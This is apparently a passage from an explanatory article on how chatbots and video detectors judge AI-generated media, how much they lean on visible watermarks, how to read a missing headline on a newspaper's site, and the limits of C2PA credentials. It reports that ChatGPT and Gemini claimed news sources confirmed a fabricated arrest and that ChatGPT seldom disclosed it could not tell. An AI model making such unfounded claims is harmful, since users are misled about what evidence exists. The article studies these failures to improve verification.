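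| Chatbot | With the mark | With the mark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

A refusal to answer counted as a failure. The test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. But the difference between the two columns shows that the mark strongly affected the answers.

In one case, Grok detected the Sora mark but treated the AI tool's label as a broadcaster's logo, describing a fake clip about fighter jets as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist. For a video without the mark, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed or were consistent with the arrest of a six-year-old, which never happened. An assistant that says news sources support a video should therefore link to the reports so that the user can check them.

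OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. Gemini did better with images from Google's own generator, identifying all five even after the visible marks were gone. Google says its SynthID tool can identify such images.

A larger experiment also found that some models depend on the watermark. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used generated videos of activities such as cutting and tapping, which many people watch for their relaxing sounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 96% of the Sora 2 videos fake with the watermark and 25% without it. It labeled between 24% and 30% of comparable videos from three other generators fake, so its apparent skill with Sora came almost entirely from the watermark. GPT-4o labeled only 3% of the Sora 2 videos fake with the watermark and 6% without it. The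 researchers had removed watermarks from the real videos, so the watermark appeared only on generated ones.

Wang, Liu and Sun tested that missing case by adding a false Sora 2 mark to real videos. They first trained detectors on marked AI videos and unmarked real ones. The table shows how often four of the ten detectors classified videos correctly; the first three are vision-language models:

| Detector | AI videos, marked | AI videos, mark removed | Real videos, unmarked | Real videos, false mark |
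|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 51.8% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% | 69.3% | 86.4% | 77.8% |

Adding a false watermark to real videos made Video-LLaVA and DuB3D-FF call more of them fake, but didn't significantly change either Qwen model's results. Removing the watermark from AI videos made all four models detect fewer of them. Damage from the editing explains little of this, because erasing an unrelated patch of the same size changed accuracy by at most two points. When the researchers took watermarks into account in training, the detectors regained three to four points on both tests.

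Professional fact-checkers treat a visible AI logo as a lead. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, saw the Google Veo logo on a viral clip but noted that someone could add such a logo to an authentic video. It confirmed the clip's origin with a Google image search, which labeled the video "Made with Google AI".

A visible AI mark is good evidence that a video is AI-generated, as long as few people add the mark to real footage to discredit it. The absence of a mark is poor evidence that a video is real, because people who want an AI video to look real will remove the mark.

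### Checking a headline on the outlet's own site

Suppose a user sends an assistant a screenshot of a dramatic headline under a famous newspaper's masthead and asks whether it is real. The assistant finds the newspaper's official site without relying on any address in the screenshot, searches for the headline, and finds no such story.

How much this proves depends on how likely the search was to find a genuine story. If that chance is r, and a fake never appears on the site, the odds become:

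odds genuine after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − r)

With even odds at the start and invented values of r, the results are:

| Search | r | Probability that the story is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, up-to-date archive | 95% | 5% |
| Search with some gaps | 80% | 17% |
| Poor index or very recent story | 40% | 38% |

The assistant may say that the newspaper probably didn't publish the story if the archive is good, but should say only that it couldn't confirm publication if the index is poor. Either way, it may not conclude that the reported event didn't happen without a separate search for evidence about the event.

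Several ordinary problems can lower r. The newspaper may have deleted the story or rewritten its headline, so the assistant should also search for distinctive phrases, the author's name and archived copies. A paywall may hide the text that would match the screenshot, even if the headline is public. A search engine may not have indexed a new story yet, or the publisher may block the assistant's software.

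The assistant can test its search by looking for another story the newspaper is known to have published around the same time. If it can't find that one either, the missing headline means little. A denial from the newspaper would be much stronger evidence than an empty search. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, likewise advises people to look beyond chatbots to credible primary sources.

If the search finds the headline, the assistant still has to compare the date, text and picture, since the altered CNN screenshot also had a real headline. A report elsewhere that only cites the newspaper isn't confirmation, as the fake Le Point article showed.

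### Objections to checking origin

One objection is that these checks cover too few images to replace judgements based on appearance. Content Credentials are optional, and many genuine images don't have them. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. Not every AI company adds watermarks, either. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, told 404 Media that it was only a matter of time before someone released a video model without Sora's safeguards. Even companies that add both kinds of label may apply them unevenly. *OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly* reports finding C2PA metadata on Sora videos only when they had been downloaded without the visible mark.

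These gaps justify leaving many images unverified, but they don't make a copied logo better evidence. If an assistant can't check an image's origin, it can still assess the claim from other reports.

Credentials also establish where content came from, not whether it is true, as C2PA acknowledges. They are useful because a reader who knows the publisher can use that publisher's record to judge a story it really issued.

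C2PA expects applications to mark verified content with a badge or icon, which a forger can copy. The application should therefore show its result outside the image, where the image's creator can't draw. For the same reason, a vision-language model should run the check on the original file or get the result directly from a trusted tool, rather than read it from the image.
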